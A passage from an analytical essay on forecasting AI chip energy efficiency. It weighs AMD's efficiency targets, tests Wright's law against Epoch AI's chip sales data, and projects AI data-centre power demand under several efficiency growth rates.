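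The score combined AI and scientific computing, weighted by how much electricity each was expected to use worldwide. AMD revised those estimates every year as AI grew, and AI ended up with 87% of the weight. Part of any change in the score could therefore come from changes in the weights.

The goal for 2030 leaves more room for judgement. AMD scores training and inference separately and averages the two. Arithmetic speed now makes up 70% of the training score and 35% of the inference score, and memory and network bandwidth make up the rest. AMD updated these weights after setting the goal. In AMD's *From Chips to Clusters*, arithmetic speed made up 45% of the inference score and memory bandwidth 32.5%. Memory bandwidth now makes up 50%.

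The score also depends on the assumption that developers will use shorter formats each year. For inference, the share of operations in 16-bit formats falls from 66% in 2024 to 15% in 2026, while FP4 rises from zero to 40%. If each halving of the bits doubles the speed, this change would raise the combined score by about a fifth even if nothing else improved.

AMD scored 1.7 in 2025, slightly below its planned 1.9, and 4.0 in 2026, above the planned 3.2. For 2026 it lacked complete measurements of its newest GPU and filled the gaps with a model, which it expects to be accurate to within 5%. To reach 20 by 2030, AMD needs another fivefold gain in four years, or 50% a year. This rate is within the range of the projections above, though they use a different measure.

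AMD's estimate of the industry-wide trend is more useful for a forecast. The company estimates that its goal exceeds the industry's trend from 2018 to 2025 by almost a factor of three. If this compares total gains, the industry trend is about a 6.7-fold gain in six years, or 37% a year. AMD also says its fourfold gain is more than double the historical trend at the same point, which fits that reading. That rate falls between those of Pilz and colleagues and of Rahman, but AMD's index includes bandwidth as well as arithmetic.

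### Whether production predicts better than time

Under Wright's law, efficiency would depend on how many AI chips the industry has made, not on the year. The recent surge in production offers a chance to test this. Epoch AI estimates quarterly spending on AI chips and the performance bought per dollar. Multiplying the two gives the total computing performance sold, which rose 3.8-fold in 2024 and 3.1-fold in 2025. Spending rose 3.1-fold and 1.6-fold in those years.

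If production drives efficiency, efficiency should have improved faster during the boom, but the improvement sped up only modestly, if at all. In bit-operations per joule, NVIDIA's GPUs improved by 28% a year from the V100 in 2017 to the H100 in 2022, and by 28% to 36% a year from the H100 to Rubin in 2026, depending on Rubin's actual power draw.

Wright's law would probably have predicted a larger gain in performance per watt than the exponential trend did. Suppose cumulative production doubled every year before 2022 and tripled every year afterwards. If performance per watt rises 28% with each doubling, it rises about 47% with each tripling. After four years of tripling, Wright's law would predict a 4.7-fold gain, and the exponential trend would predict a 2.7-fold gain. The actual gain was between 2.7- and 3.4-fold, closer to the exponential trend. The assumed doubling is only illustrative,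 because Epoch AI's sales data before 2023 are too sparse to check it.

One comparison between two periods isn't conclusive, and an effect might not be visible yet. Companies take years to design a chip and longer to develop a manufacturing process, so the money that AI brought in after 2022 may mostly benefit future chips. Much of the relevant experience also comes from other products. Dean estimates that AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's capacity for its two most advanced processes in 2023, with most of the rest going to customers such as phone makers. If so, a boom in AI chips would barely have changed the cumulative production of those processes.

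Epoch AI found that performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. The faster growth mainly reflects when Blackwell reached customers, although it resembles the acceleration that Wright's law predicts. Over the full three years, growth averaged 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 36% to 66%.

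### Whether the measures will still fit new kinds of chip

Nearly all of these trends come from GPUs and similar chips, and designs are becoming more varied. Groq's chips, for example, keep their data in on-chip memory and have no high-bandwidth memory, so a trend in that memory's bandwidth leaves them out. Other designs use different basic operations, which makes it harder to say what counts as one FLOP. If such chips become dominant, a trend fitted to GPU datasheets could miss a large gain in useful work per joule, or show a gain that users don't get in practice.

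Koomey's law survived the change from vacuum tubes to transistors, and it is usually cited to show that broad trends have outlasted bigger changes. But Koomey's record rated whole computers by the calculations they could complete, a measure that still made sense when the components changed. Peak FLOP/s per watt is more closely tied to one kind of chip. Efficiency also varied so widely between computers during the change to transistors that a forecast for a typical machine would have been little use to a particular buyer.

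The objection justifies widening the error bars on a forecast to 2030 more than it justifies abandoning the trend. NVIDIA's GPUs accounted for about 80% of the spending in Epoch AI's data for the last quarter of 2025, and even people who expect a shift to other designs think GPUs will probably dominate until about 2028. After that, forecasting completed work per joule, such as tokens generated by a specified model, would be safer than forecasting FLOP per joule.

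### From efficiency to power demand

One reason to forecast performance per watt is to estimate how much electricity AI will need. Power equals operations per second divided by operations per joule, so:

growth factor of power = growth factor of computing ÷ growth factor of efficiency

If computing triples in a year and efficiency rises by 40%, power demand rises by a factor of 3 ÷ 1.4, or about 2.1.

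The formula agrees reasonably well with past data. Pilz and colleagues found that the speed of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year and their efficiency by 34%, which implies that power grew 1.9-fold, close to the 2.0-fold growth they found. Epoch AI likewise finds that the power needed to train the most advanced models has been doubling every year. Since mid-2024, the record power capacity of an AI data centre has grown faster, doubling every ten months, or 2.3-fold a year. With efficiency rising by 40% a year, computing at the largest site could grow 3.2-fold a year.

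Such a calculation can be wrong. In April 2025, Dean forecast that AI data centres would need 15 gigawatts in 2025, 29 in 2026 and 62 in 2027. Epoch AI estimates that their total capacity was about 30 gigawatts in the last quarter of 2025, twice Dean's forecast for that year.

Higher chip sales explain part of the difference. Dean expected chips equivalent to 11 million H100s in 2025, and Epoch AI's sales estimates imply about 16 million. But total sales since 2023 were equivalent to about 22 million H100s, not much more than the 18 million Dean expected to be available by the end of 2025. The rest of the difference must come from more power per unit of computing, or from differences in what the two estimates include. Dean allowed about 750 watts per H100 equivalent, while Epoch AI's two estimates together imply well over 1,000.

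The next table projects four years ahead from 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. It assumes that total computing grows 2.25-fold a year, the rate Dean projected up to 2027. At that rate, total computing would be 26 times as large after four years.

| Annual growth in efficiency | Increase in power demand | Power demand after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 34% | 7.9 times | 240 gigawatts |
| 40% | 6.7 times | 200 gigawatts |
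| 55% | 4.4 times | 130 gigawatts |

Projected demand differs by about 110 gigawatts between the slowest and fastest rates of efficiency growth, which is more than three times the total for 2025. Growth in computing is a larger uncertainty. With efficiency growing by 40% a year, demand would reach about 125 gigawatts if computing doubled every year and more than 600 if it tripled. The two growth rates may also be linked, because more efficient chips make computation cheaper and could lead people to use more of it.

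Applying a chip trend to a whole data centre adds another source of error. Epoch AI estimates that GPUs use only about 40% of the power in AI data centres. If new GPUs were twice as efficient but the other equipment used as much energy per operation as before, total energy per operation would fall by only about 20%. The table would apply to a whole data centre only if the other equipment improved at the same pace as the GPUs.

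Two hundred gigawatts is about 16% of Dean's figure for total US generating capacity, so the electricity supply may limit how fast computing can grow. *The Rise of "Watt's Law"*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that AI capability will depend on available power multiplied by the efficiency of the whole system. It does not claim that this law guarantees a rate of doubling, so a forecaster still has to assume one. If power for AI could grow by only 50% a year, computing would increase 16-fold in four years with efficiency growing by 34% a year, and 29-fold with efficiency growing by 55%.
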